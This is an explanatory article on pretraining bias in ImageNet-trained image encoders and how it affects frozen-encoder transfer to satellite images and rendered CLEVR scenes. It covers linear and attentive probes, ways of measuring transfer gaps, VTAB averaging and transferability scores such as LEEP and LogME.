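# Pretraining bias in ImageNet-trained representations and its effect on transfer to satellite images and synthetic scenes

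## Datasets, pretraining and the linear probe

Pretraining bias is the mismatch between what a neural network learns to keep about an image during pretraining and what a later task needs. The term comes up in transfer learning, where practitioners train a network once on a large collection of images (pretraining) and then reuse it for another problem (the downstream task). They reuse the encoder, or backbone, which turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers called the representation. Often they freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and train only a small classifier on the representation.

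ImageNet is the usual pretraining dataset, and people use ImageNet encoders even on images that look nothing like it. Vir (2025), in *Balanced Multi-Task Attention for Satellite Image Classification*, attributes this practice in satellite imaging to a shortage of large labelled datasets. It isn't obvious that the practice hurts performance much. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017), in *EuroSAT*, reviewed earlier satellite work and judged that ImageNet features "generalized well" despite coming from "a totally different domain". But they were writing mainly about fine-tuned networks, whose weights were also updated during training on satellite images. A frozen encoder cannot adapt in this way, so it is a harder test. Any shortfall is the transfer gap, meaning the difference between an encoder's result on a downstream task and that of a stated comparison, such as an encoder pretrained on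 satellite images.

### ImageNet and Places

ImageNet labels each image with exactly one noun from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words by meaning. By 2014 it contained about 14 million images across 21,841 WordNet entries. Most research uses ImageNet-1k, a subset from an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images in each. ImageNet's makers collected the photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the thing named.

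ImageNet's labels mostly name objects, partly by design. When the organisers added a task that required drawing a box around the object, they dropped classes that could not be boxed, such as "New Zealand beach". A year later they swapped in 90 dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. In the average class, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture and appears 1.61 times, so a typical ImageNet photograph shows one or two fairly large examples of the object.

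Places is the standard alternative to ImageNet, and its labels name surroundings. In *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) started with words that could finish the sentence "I am in a place" and collected 10,624,928 images in 434 categories. Experiments often use the subsets Places205, with about 2.4 million training images, and Places365-Standard, with 1.8 million. In ImageNet, "elevator" is an object, while in Places it can mean the door, the interior or the lobby, depending on where the photographer stood. Places is also more varied than ImageNet, at least within the 88 scene categories that both share with SUN, an older scene collection. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to pick the most similar-looking pair from a mixture of all three, the pair came from ImageNet 33% of the time and from Places 17%.

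### Pretraining with and without labels

In supervised pretraining, the simpler kind, the encoder feeds a final layer with one output per class, and training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. Researchers then discard the final layer and keep the encoder. Much of the research on transfer uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, as the encoder. Its last step averages each of 2,048 feature maps over the whole image, producing a vector of length 2,048. This length is called the backbone dimension, $D$.

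Self-supervised pretraining uses no human labels. A common method makes two altered views of an image and trains the network to give both views similar outputs. Bordes, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *A surprisingly simple technique to control the pretraining bias for better transfer*, made the views with random cropping, horizontal flips, colour jitter, conversion to grey and solarisation (inverting the bright pixels). An encoder $f$ maps the image to a representation of $D$ numbers, and a small extra network called the projector, $g$, maps those to $K$ numbers. The loss applies to the projector's output, $g(f(x))$, rather than to the representation $f(x)$. The projector is discarded after training, but Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, found that training with a nonlinear one substantially improves the encoder's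 representation.

Matching alone has a trivial solution, which is to output the same vector for every image. Methods that match views differ largely in how they rule this out, while others set the network a different exercise altogether. Six names recur in the literature on transfer:

- SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, pulls the two views of an image together and pushes them away from the other images in the same training batch.
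- VICReg pulls the two views together, keeps each output value varying across the batch, and pushes the covariances between different output values towards zero. (The names of these three loss terms, variance, invariance and covariance, supply the title of *VICReg* (2021).)
- BYOL trains a network to predict, from one view, the output that a slowly updated copy of the same network gives for the other view.
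- Masked autoencoders hide most of an image's patches and train the network to fill in the missing pixels.
- DINO trains a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher" on different crops of an image, where the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.
- CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture lands near its own caption and far from other captions.

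CLIP is the odd one out, since captions are a kind of human label and its training images come from the wider web.

### Satellite images and rendered scenes

EuroSAT contains 27,000 images cut from those of Sentinel-2, a European Earth-observation satellite. Each measures 64 by 64 pixels at 10 metres per pixel, so it covers a square of ground 640 metres across. Helber and colleagues gathered them from cities in 34 European countries, at all times of year, and checked every label by hand. The task is to assign each image to one of ten land-cover classes: annual crops, permanent crops, pasture, forest, herbaceous vegetation, highway, industrial buildings, residential buildings, river, and sea or lake. The satellite records 13 spectral bands, but ImageNet encoders take ordinary colour images, so there is also a version with only red, green and blue.

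At this resolution, the images show few objects in the everyday sense. Vir notes that rivers and highways both appear as grey lines, and that crops differ mainly in colour and texture. People find the task moderately hard. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, showed human raters 20 examples per class without explanation, and the raters classified 86.5% of new images correctly.

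RESISC45 has 31,500 colour images from Google Earth, each 256 by 256 pixels, with 700 in each of 45 classes. Resolution ranges from about 30 to 0.2 metres per pixel, and the sharpest images show ships and tennis courts, which have their own classes. This finer detail makes RESISC45 more like ImageNet than EuroSAT is, even though both contain overhead views. ImageNet encoders remain a normal starting point for RESISC45. For example, *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) fine-tunes two of them, ResNet-50 and VGG16.

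CLEVR consists entirely of rendered images. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, used the graphics program Blender to render 100,000 scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. The objects come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours and are placed at random, and the camera and lights shift slightly between scenes. Johnson and colleagues built the dataset to test systems that answer questions about pictures, and those systems already relied on an ImageNet-pretrained network, which was not fine-tuned, to process the images. Zhai and colleagues later dropped the questions and made two classification tasks from the pictures. The counting task has eight classes, one for each possible number of objects. In the distance task, the label is the depth of the object nearest the camera, sorted into six bins. People find the counting task easy and scored 99.0% on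 it.

| Task | What the label names | Classes | Accuracy of a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | land cover | 10 | 10% |
| RESISC45 | type of scene from above | 45 | 2.2% |
| CLEVR counting | number of objects | 8 | 12.5% |
| CLEVR distance | depth of the nearest object | 6 | 16.7% |

Uneven class sizes can slightly raise the accuracy a classifier gets by always predicting the largest class. EuroSAT's classes hold 2,000 to 3,000 images each, so this classifier would score at most about 11%. On CLEVR distance, it would score above 16.7% if one depth bin held more images than the others.

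### The linear probe

The most common test of a frozen encoder is the linear probe. For an image $x$ the encoder gives $f(x)$, a column of $D$ numbers. A probe for $C$ classes has a weight matrix $W$ with $C$ rows and $D$ columns, plus a vector $b$ of $C$ offsets. It computes one score per class, $Wf(x)+b$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp\left(w_c^\top f(x) + b_c\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp\left(w_j^\top f(x) + b_j\right)}$$

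Here $w_c$ is row $c$ of $W$. Given $N$ labelled images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, training looks for the $W$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$L(W,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

and leaves $f$ alone. Bordes and colleagues, for instance, train their probes for 100 passes through the data with AdamW, a standard optimiser.

With $D = 2{,}048$ and ten classes, as for EuroSAT, $W$ has $10 \times 2{,}048 = 20{,}480$ weights, and the offsets bring the total to 20,490 parameters. The ResNet-50 encoder has more than 23 million. Researchers like such a small probe because it can do little more than weigh up what the encoder already supplies. Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) freeze their encoders for this reason in *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*, as they want to study the representation rather than its value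 as a starting point for further training.

A linear probe draws a flat boundary between any two classes, so a low score can mean either that $f(x)$ lacks the information or that it contains the information in a form that no flat boundary separates. Nonlinear probes and fine-tuning help to distinguish these cases. A wider encoder also comes with a larger probe. With ten classes, the probe has 327,680 weights at $D = 32{,}768$, the largest width that Bordes and colleagues tried.

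### Why a gap is likely, and what could cause it

A photograph labelled "beagle" keeps that label if the dog moves from left to right, a second dog is added, or the camera moves back a few metres. Supervised training lowers the loss by giving all these pictures the same label, and one way to do that is to make their representations nearly identical. A representation that ignores such a change is invariant to it. The network can still represent the position, number and distance of the dogs, but doing so does not lower the loss, so training may discard the information about number and distance that the CLEVR tasks require.

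Pretraining without labels can have the same problem. Two random crops of a CLEVR scene might show four objects and seven, but an objective such as SimCLR's would still pull their representations together. Cropping can also conflict with the task during fine-tuning. *Big Transfer (BiT)*, a study of large pretrained encoders, normally includes random cropping in its fine-tuning recipe but omits it for the two CLEVR tasks, because a crop can change the correct answer.

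Bordes and colleagues made such losses visible with a second network that generates images from a representation. They interpret whatever changes between images generated from the same representation as information it doesn't hold. When they used a photograph of a dog and a SimCLR encoder with only 512 output values, the dog's pose and shadow differed between images. The images varied more with a supervised encoder of the same size. A handful of images are too few to show how common this loss is, but it is the kind that was predicted.

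Pretraining bias should affect transfer to EuroSAT differently, if at all. Each EuroSAT label describes the whole patch, so the position of a river, for example, hardly matters. The patches also have no natural "up", and Vir rotates the training images by quarter turns without changing their labels. Losing colour information is more likely to hurt, because colour helps to tell crops apart and self-supervised training with colour jitter teaches a network to disregard it. Even this is uncertain, because Vir jitters colours by up to 30% while training on EuroSAT itself and still reaches 97.23%, so the classes clearly remain distinguishable under some jitter. Gaps on satellite images and on rendered scenes may therefore have different causes, and there are three main candidates.

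The gap in transfer could come from the pretraining images. ImageNet has few overhead views and few rendered cylinders, so an encoder may never have developed features for them. Every dataset also contains patterns that come from how people collected it, known as dataset bias, and an encoder may have learned to rely on them. If the images are the main cause, pretraining on satellite images with the same objective should close most of the gap on EuroSAT.

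The bias could come from the training objective, including the labels. If so, the encoder discards position or colour because the objective encourages this, and more varied photographs won't help while the training task stays the same. Training on the same photographs with a different task should help.

The representation could also be too small. Bordes and colleagues favour this explanation, or at least treat size as the easiest thing to change. When an encoder outputs only 512 or 2,048 numbers, features that serve the pretraining task crowd out others, and a larger dimension $D$ should preserve more of them. The effects of size and objective are hard to separate completely, because a small representation does the most harm when the objective favours the wrong features for the downstream task.

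Bordes and colleagues use "pretraining bias" for the mismatch between the pretraining task and the downstream one. More broadly, the term also covers a mismatch in the images. Testing the effect of one source of mismatch means changing it while holding the others fixed. Swapping ImageNet for Places in supervised training doesn't do this, because it changes the photographs and also replaces object labels with scene labels. Kotar and colleagues avoid this problem by pretraining without labels. They also cut each of the larger datasets down to ImageNet's 1.3 million images, so that a difference in results can't come from the amount of data.

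## How a transfer gap is measured

### Four comparisons

The size of a transfer gap, and sometimes its sign, depends on the comparison. Let $A(f)$ be the test accuracy of a linear probe on a frozen encoder $f$, and let $f_{\text{IN}}$ be an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. The main gaps are

$$
\begin{aligned}
G_{\text{domain}} &= A(f_{\text{dom}}) - A(f_{\text{IN}}) \\
G_{\text{scratch}} &= A_{\text{scratch}} - A(f_{\text{IN}}) \\
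G_{\text{tune}} &= A_{\text{tuned}} - A(f_{\text{IN}}) \\
G_{\text{layer}} &= \max_{\ell} A\big(f_{\text{IN}}^{(\ell)}\big) - A(f_{\text{IN}})
\end{aligned}
$$

A positive gap means that the frozen ImageNet encoder did worse than the alternative.

The alternative in $G_{\text{domain}}$ is $f_{\text{dom}}$, an encoder pretrained on images like those of the task, ideally with the same objective and architecture. The alternative in $G_{\text{scratch}}$ is a network trained from random weights on only the task's labelled images. $G_{\text{scratch}}$ grows with the number of labels and with how carefully the network is designed.

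$G_{\text{tune}}$ compares the frozen encoder with the same encoder after fine-tuning. It is usually positive, since fine-tuning starts from the same weights and can improve them. $G_{\text{layer}}$ compares the encoder's output with the output of its best layer, $f_{\text{IN}}^{(\ell)}$. A large value means the network computed something useful partway through and then lost it or made it harder to extract. This gap can't be negative if the final layer is among the candidates. Choosing the best layer on the test images inflates the gap, so the choice should use separate validation images.

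These comparisons give very different results on EuroSAT. In *Seasonal Contrast* (2021), a linear classifier on a supervised ImageNet ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, scored 86.44%. The same study also pretrained ResNet-18 on a million satellite images using several methods, including its own, SeCo, and MoCo-v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR.

| Alternative to the frozen ImageNet ResNet-18 (86.44%) | Accuracy | Gap in points |
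|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 pretrained on satellite images with MoCo-v2 | 83.72% | −2.72 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on satellite images with SeCo | 93.14% | +6.70 |
| Vir's network, trained from scratch | 97.23% | +10.79 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 98.57% | +12.13 |

The last two rows are only rough guides because they involve different networks and come from other studies. Even so, the two satellite encoders are enough to change the sign of the in-domain gap, and they have the same architecture and number of pretraining images.

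The table also compares training from scratch with fine-tuning. Vir reports that the network trained from scratch came within 1.34 points of the fine-tuned ResNet-50 result, which is taken from Helber and colleagues. The error rates are 2.77% and 1.43%, so the fine-tuned network makes about half as many errors. The gap also depends on how much work went into designing the network trained from scratch. Vir's first two designs scored 94.30% and 95.98%, which would have left gaps of 4.27 and 2.59 points.

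On EuroSAT, ImageNet pretraining therefore looks harmful when a frozen ResNet-18 is compared with a good network trained from scratch, but helpful when the ImageNet network is fine-tuned. *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) reports that, after fine-tuning, networks pretrained on any of three labelled collections of overhead images did better than networks trained from scratch but worse than networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on a fourth collection, SAT-6, sometimes gave worse results than no pretraining. Describing the pretraining data as "in-domain" is evidently not enough to define the comparison.

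### Ways to read out a representation

The formulas above assume a linear probe, but researchers also use other read-outs, and each can miss something different.

A nearest-neighbour read-out, or k-NN, needs no training. It computes the representation of every labelled image, finds the $k$ closest to that of a test image, and takes a vote among their labels. Distance depends on all the values in the representation. If only a few values carry information about land cover and hundreds of others vary for unrelated reasons, those others will largely determine which images are nearest. A linear probe can give them small weights.

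The linear probe misses information that no flat boundary separates. For example, the correct class may depend on whether two values in the representation have the same sign. A small nonlinear network can learn such a rule. Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, used one with a single hidden layer of 256 units. For a representation of 2,048 values and ten classes, this network has 527,114 parameters, about 26 times as many as the linear probe. It can therefore overfit a small set of labels, and a good score could partly reflect computation that the network itself has learned.

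An attentive probe uses features from before the encoder reduces the image to one vector. It suits vision transformers, which cut an image into patches (often 16 by 16 pixels) and output one vector per patch. Many also output a class token, a single vector for the whole image. A standard linear probe uses the class token or the average of the patch vectors. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of spatial abilities, includes attentive probes because this kind of global pooling can lose local information.

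*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes a simple version. Let $X$ be a matrix with one column for each of the $N$ patches. The probe learns $M$ query vectors $u_j$, and for each one it computes

$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j), \qquad y_j = W_j X a_j.$$

The first step scores every patch against the query and turns the scores into $N$ positive weights that add up to one. The second takes the weighted average of the patches and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_j$. The probe then joins $y_1,\dots,y_M$ end to end and applies a linear classifier. The encoder stays frozen. Each $y_j$ is still based on an average, so a query that attends only to cubes could return nearly the same vector for one cube as for three identical ones, and even this probe might count objects poorly.

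The choice of read-out affects accuracy a great deal for some encoders and hardly at all for others. The table lists accuracies on ImageNet itself from the same study, whose fine-tuning figures come from the original papers. ViT-B is a common mid-sized vision transformer.

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, ViT-B | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
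| DINO, ViT-B | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 64.8% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 77.7% |

The masked autoencoder trails DINO by 30 points under k-NN but leads by 0.8 after fine-tuning. *Attention, Please!* attributes this to masked training optimising the patch vectors, while DINO also trains a vector for the whole image. The masked autoencoder's linear score of 67.7% would be poor evidence that it lacks the information needed for the task, since an attentive probe adds 7.9 points without changing the encoder. Fine-tuning adds another 8 points, but the encoder may have already held the extra information in a form the probe could not use, or may have learned it during fine-tuning.

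These results are for the pretraining dataset, which has more than a million labels. When Agrawal and colleagues tried attentive probes on overhead images with 210 to 3,150 labels, average accuracy changed by less than a point for every encoder except DINOv3-SAT, a satellite version of a later DINO model, which gained 6.0 points. Much of its low accuracy came from the class token. On UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs, replacing the token with the average of the patch vectors raised its linear-probe accuracy from 72.7% to 84.9%. The version pretrained on web images stayed at 95.2% after the same replacement. This gap isn't $G_{\text{layer}}$, because the two vectors come from the same depth of the network, but in both cases the encoder falls short of what its own outputs can support.

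The choice of read-out can also reverse a transfer gap. Corley, Dodhia and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting pre-trained remote sensing model benchmarks*, retested SeCo against the ImageNet ResNet-18 on EuroSAT. With the same encoders and the same images, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, SeCo led by 3.17 points under a linear probe (96.30% to 93.13%), but the ImageNet model led by 3.97 points under k-NN with three neighbours (90.54% to 86.57%).

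Corley and colleagues recommend k-NN because it leaves researchers fewer settings to choose, which helps reproducibility, but it puts masked models at a disadvantage. On the datasets of Agrawal and colleagues, the linear probe beat k-NN by an average of 22.9 points for a large masked autoencoder but only 5.5 for the web-pretrained DINOv3. A study that compares pretraining objectives with k-NN alone therefore partly measures how closely similar images sit in each model's feature space. It seems safer to report both k-NN and linear-probe results, and to treat a gap as reliable when it has the same sign under both.

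If nonlinear and attentive probes fail along with the linear probe, the information is more likely to be absent from the representation, though a flexible probe may also fail because it was trained on too few labels.

### Image size, normalisation and other details

ImageNet encoders usually train on images of 224 by 224 pixels, but convolutional encoders also accept EuroSAT's 64 by 64 images without resizing. Corley and colleagues show how much skipping the resizing hurts performance. They tested two frozen ResNet-50s on EuroSAT, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other pretrained with MoCo-v2 on satellite images, using k-NN with five neighbours.

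| Encoder | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, satellite images (MoCo-v2) | 94.11% | 95.76% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.09% | 91.17% |
| ResNet-50, random weights | 59.92% | 73.76% |

Enlarging the images cut the in-domain gap from 12.02 points to 4.59. Interpolation adds no detail about the ground, so most of the original gap was not caused by missing information in the images. A likely reason is that ResNet-50 shrinks each side of its input by a factor of 32, which leaves a 2-by-2 grid at the last layer for a 64-pixel image and a 7-by-7 grid for the enlarged one. The patterns in the small image are also smaller than those the encoder's filters learned to detect.

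The same correction applies to the earlier result for SeCo. With a linear probe, enlarging the images raised the ImageNet ResNet-18 from 86.44% to 93.13%, nearly matching SeCo's published score of 93.14% on small images. SeCo also improved with larger images, but its lead shrank by more than half.

Normalisation also affects measured accuracy. Inputs to ImageNet encoders are normally standardised by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. Users of Sentinel-2 images often divide the raw sensor values by 10,000 instead, which converts them to reflectance, the share of sunlight that the ground reflects. For the ImageNet ResNet-50 on enlarged EuroSAT images, switching from reflectance to standardisation raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. The effect isn't always this large. When Agrawal and colleagues normalised inputs to SatMAE, a masked autoencoder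 for satellite images, with ImageNet's statistics instead of SatMAE's own, its results changed by about a point at most.

With suitable inputs, whether satellite pretraining beats ImageNet pretraining depends on the satellite dataset. Corley and colleagues found that the ImageNet ResNet-50 beat the satellite-pretrained one on RESISC45, by 77.48% to 73.24%. The two encoders were pretrained with different objectives as well as different images, so neither this result nor the EuroSAT one isolates the effect of the images.

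Simple baselines help to interpret transfer scores. Corley and colleagues described each EuroSAT image by the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of its three colour channels. k-NN on those 12 numbers scored 76.94%, higher than the randomly initialised ResNet-50 at either size. If an ImageNet encoder scores 82% on EuroSAT, only about five points of that are therefore evidence that it captures anything beyond overall colour and contrast.

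The main hidden setting in a linear probe is regularisation. Many probes minimise $L(W,b) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. Corley and colleagues point out that the scikit-learn library applies such a penalty by default, while the Adam optimiser in the PyTorch library doesn't. This matters most when labels are scarce. With 1,000 labelled images and representations of 2,048 values, a linear probe can usually fit every training label perfectly, even if the labels are random, so the penalty strongly affects how it classifies new images. For the same reason, a fair comparison of narrow and wide representations needs a separate choice of $\lambda$ for each width. The number of labels also affects the gap directly. Agrawal and colleagues found the largest differences between paired encoders when they used only 1% to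 5% of the labels.

Some tests are too easy to reveal a gap. According to *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), every fine-tuned network with an ImageNet accuracy above 60% exceeded 98.5% on EuroSAT, and most exceeded 99%. In a test set like Vir's, which has 4,050 images, differences in that range come from a few dozen images. SAT-6 is even easier, since the simple image statistics reach 99.60% on it. A small gap on such a test is weak evidence about the representation. EuroSAT is nearly this easy for fine-tuned networks, but it still leaves room for differences between frozen encoders.

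Finally, an encoder may have seen the test images during pretraining. RemoteCLIP continues CLIP's training on captioned overhead images, which included two of the five datasets that Agrawal and colleagues used. On those two, it beat CLIP by 2.5 and 4.2 points in linear probing, compared with 0.4 to 1.7 points on the other three. The difference could have other causes, but Agrawal and colleagues sensibly excluded the two datasets from their conclusion. Nobody can run the same check on encoders such as CLIP whose web-scale training data cannot be inspected.

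### Averages over many tasks

Many studies summarise transfer with one average over a set of tasks, usually the VTAB benchmark of Zhai and colleagues. Its 19 tasks fall into natural, specialised and structured groups. EuroSAT and RESISC45 are in the specialised group, and both CLEVR tasks are in the structured group.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, tested how far the ranking of 32 models depends on the choice of tasks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of models and compares their order in two rankings:

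$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation equals 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The ranking on the structured tasks correlated at about 0.7 with the ranking on all 19 tasks. For single tasks, the average correlation was about 0.60, so roughly one pair of models in five changes order. The best model also differed among the three task groups.

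Models with higher overall VTAB scores tended to do worse on CLEVR distance, which tests how well they judge the depth of the nearest object. Choosing an encoder by its VTAB average could therefore lead to the wrong choice for this task. Dehghani and colleagues also note that the two CLEVR tasks share their images, so a plain average counts that type of image twice. Averaging within groups first would reduce this problem, and averaging ranks would stop tasks with a wide spread of scores from dominating, but each method involves its own judgment about which tasks matter.

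An average also has sampling error. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated it for 16 models on VTAB by bootstrapping. For each task, they drew a random sample of test images, with replacement, the same size as the original test set. They recomputed each model's accuracy, averaged it over the 19 tasks, and repeated this many times. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval. They didn't have the models' predictions for individual images, so they simulated predictions that matched the published accuracies.

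The two best models were both trained on ImageNet labels and a self-supervised task. Sup-Rotation learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, and Sup-Exemplar learned to match altered views of the same image. Sup-Rotation scored 0.3 points higher than Sup-Exemplar, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 0.8, so either could be better. They clearly outperformed plain supervised training, by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively.

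Longjohn and colleagues then rescaled each task so that its lowest observed score became 0 and its highest became 1, which put Sup-Exemplar first. They also varied the weights of the three groups. When structured tasks counted most, the top model was Rotation, which is purely self-supervised and came sixth in the plain average. For someone interested in CLEVR, that change in ranking matters far more than a 0.3-point difference at the top.

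The intervals account for chance in which test images VTAB contains, but not for the choice of the 19 tasks or the variation from retraining a model. They may also be wider than necessary for comparing two models, because the simulated answers don't preserve the models' tendency to fail on the same images. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this problem with McNemar's test, which compares two encoders using only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly.

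### Scores that predict transfer

LEEP and LogME are two well-known scores for predicting, without training anything, which of the hundreds of public encoders will transfer best. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) classes both as static, meaning they measure how well the encoder fits the new labels before any fine-tuning, although users generally want to predict accuracy after fine-tuning.

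LEEP uses the encoder's old classification layer. For each new image $x_i$, that layer gives a probability $M(x_i)_z$ to every ImageNet class $z$. LEEP estimates from the labelled images how often each new class $y$ goes with each ImageNet class, $\hat p(y \mid z)$, and then computes

$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \Big( \sum_z \hat p(y_i \mid z)\, M(x_i)_z \Big).$$

The LEEP score rises if the encoder labels most pictures of lakes "seashore" and few other pictures that way. But LEEP can only detect differences that show up in the ImageNet class probabilities. Pictures of three cubes and four cubes may well get nearly the same probabilities, even if the layer below distinguishes them. A variant called N-LEEP drops the old classification layer and clusters the new images by their representations, so it also works for encoders pretrained without labels.

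LogME works on the representation directly. It fits the labels with a linear model, and instead of picking the best weights $w$ it averages over all possible weights:

$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(y \mid F, w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

Here $F$ contains the representations of the labelled images, and $p(w)$ is a Gaussian prior over the weights. The score is the logarithm of this quantity. Averaging over the weights guards against overfitting, but the model is still linear, so LogME has the same main limitation as the linear probe.

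*PACTran* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested these scores on nine VTAB tasks and 16 ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet with different objectives. The simplest alternative was to train a linear classifier on half of the labelled sample and measure its error on the other half. The paper also proposed a new score, PACTran-Gaussian, which combines the loss of a regularised linear classifier with a penalty for solutions that are sensitive to small changes in the weights. The table shows Kendall correlations with the fine-tuned ranking, using about ten labelled images per class.

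| Score | 100 or more classes | 10–99 classes | 2–9 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEEP | 0.276 | 0.079 | 0.049 |
| LogME | 0.488 | 0.138 | 0.073 |
| N-LEEP | 0.822 | 0.520 | 0.148 |
| Linear classifier on held-out half | 0.835 | 0.482 | 0.123 |
| PACTran-Gaussian, fixed settings | 0.778 | 0.609 | 0.534 |

The tasks with the most classes all use ordinary photographs. Those with the fewest use tissue slides, mammograms and views of a rendered maze, and on these tasks LEEP and LogME are barely better than chance. The experiment can't show whether this is because the images are far from ImageNet or because these tasks had the smallest samples, sometimes just 20 images. Neither EuroSAT nor CLEVR was among the nine tasks.

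Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025), LogME reached a correlation of about 0.83 on two sets of surgical video, so distance from the pretraining data alone doesn't make it fail. Another score, TransRate, had a correlation of about −0.19 on the same videos. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) found that the average correlation for a more recent score, ETran, fell from 0.562 to 0.143 when the candidate models had been pretrained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, instead of ImageNet. This drop is a problem for using such scores to compare pretraining datasets.

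Even when a transferability score predicts model rankings well on photographs, the result may be misleading. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) ranked the 11 models of a standard test in one fixed order, mostly by size, without using the target data. This order had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the scores they tested. Differences in score also didn't reliably indicate the size of differences in accuracy. On a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of either 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

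The saving in computation is also small, because most of the work is running the images through the encoder, which LogME requires too. In the many-class tests of Ding and colleagues, running the encoder took about 3,880 billion operations, compared with 134 billion for LogME and 96 billion for the held-out linear classifier. For a task like EuroSAT or CLEVR, there is little reason to use LEEP or LogME instead of training a linear probe and checking it on held-out images.

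## Comparisons of many ImageNet models across many tasks

A linear probe tests one encoder on one task. Several groups have compared dozens of published encoders to look for patterns, such as whether encoders that do better on ImageNet also do better on other tasks.

### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor of transfer

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They tested each network as a frozen encoder under a linear classifier, as a starting point for fine-tuning, and as an architecture trained from random weights. The 12 test datasets had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each. They included food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, textures and scenes, but no satellite images or rendered scenes.

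A one-point gain means more at 98% accuracy than at 50%, so Kornblith and colleagues converted each accuracy $p$ to log odds before averaging over datasets:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 98% to about 98.7%, because both multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99 for frozen encoders, 0.96 after fine-tuning, and 0.55 for networks trained from random weights. These correlations use each network's average accuracy over 12 datasets, which hides any dataset that departs from the trend.

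The 0.99 also depended on how the networks had learned ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all 16 with the same settings. When they used publicly available weights instead, the correlation for frozen encoders was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four choices in the public training recipes:

- label smoothing, which asks the network for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class
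- dropout, which switches off random units during training
- an extra classifier attached partway through the network
- the omission of a scale parameter from the normalisation layers

All four settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, and regularisers such as label smoothing often raise it slightly. But together they lowered a frozen encoder's transfer accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of the harm. So two encoders with the same architecture and pretraining photographs can score almost the same on ImageNet and still differ greatly in transfer accuracy when frozen.

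Fine-tuning an ImageNet network beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but the margin was sometimes tiny. Inception v4, one of the stronger networks, reached 93.3% on a dataset of car models after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. The figures for an aircraft dataset were 89.0% and 88.8%. Both datasets contain ordinary photographs of objects, so resemblance to ImageNet doesn't guarantee that pretraining will help much.

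### VTAB

Unlike those 12 datasets, VTAB includes satellite images and rendered scenes. Zhai and colleagues designed it to find representations that adapt to many unseen tasks with few labels. They turned all 19 tasks into classification, dividing depth and position into bins, so that one procedure would fit them all.

- The seven natural tasks use ordinary photographs of objects, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and house numbers.
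- The four specialised tasks add tumour detection in tissue slides and grading of eye disease in retinal photographs to EuroSAT and RESISC45.
- The eight structured tasks ask about the layout of a scene. Besides CLEVR's two, they cover the position and orientation of simple shapes, the camera angle on toy figures, distances in a rendered maze, and the distance to the nearest vehicle in pictures taken from a car (KITTI).

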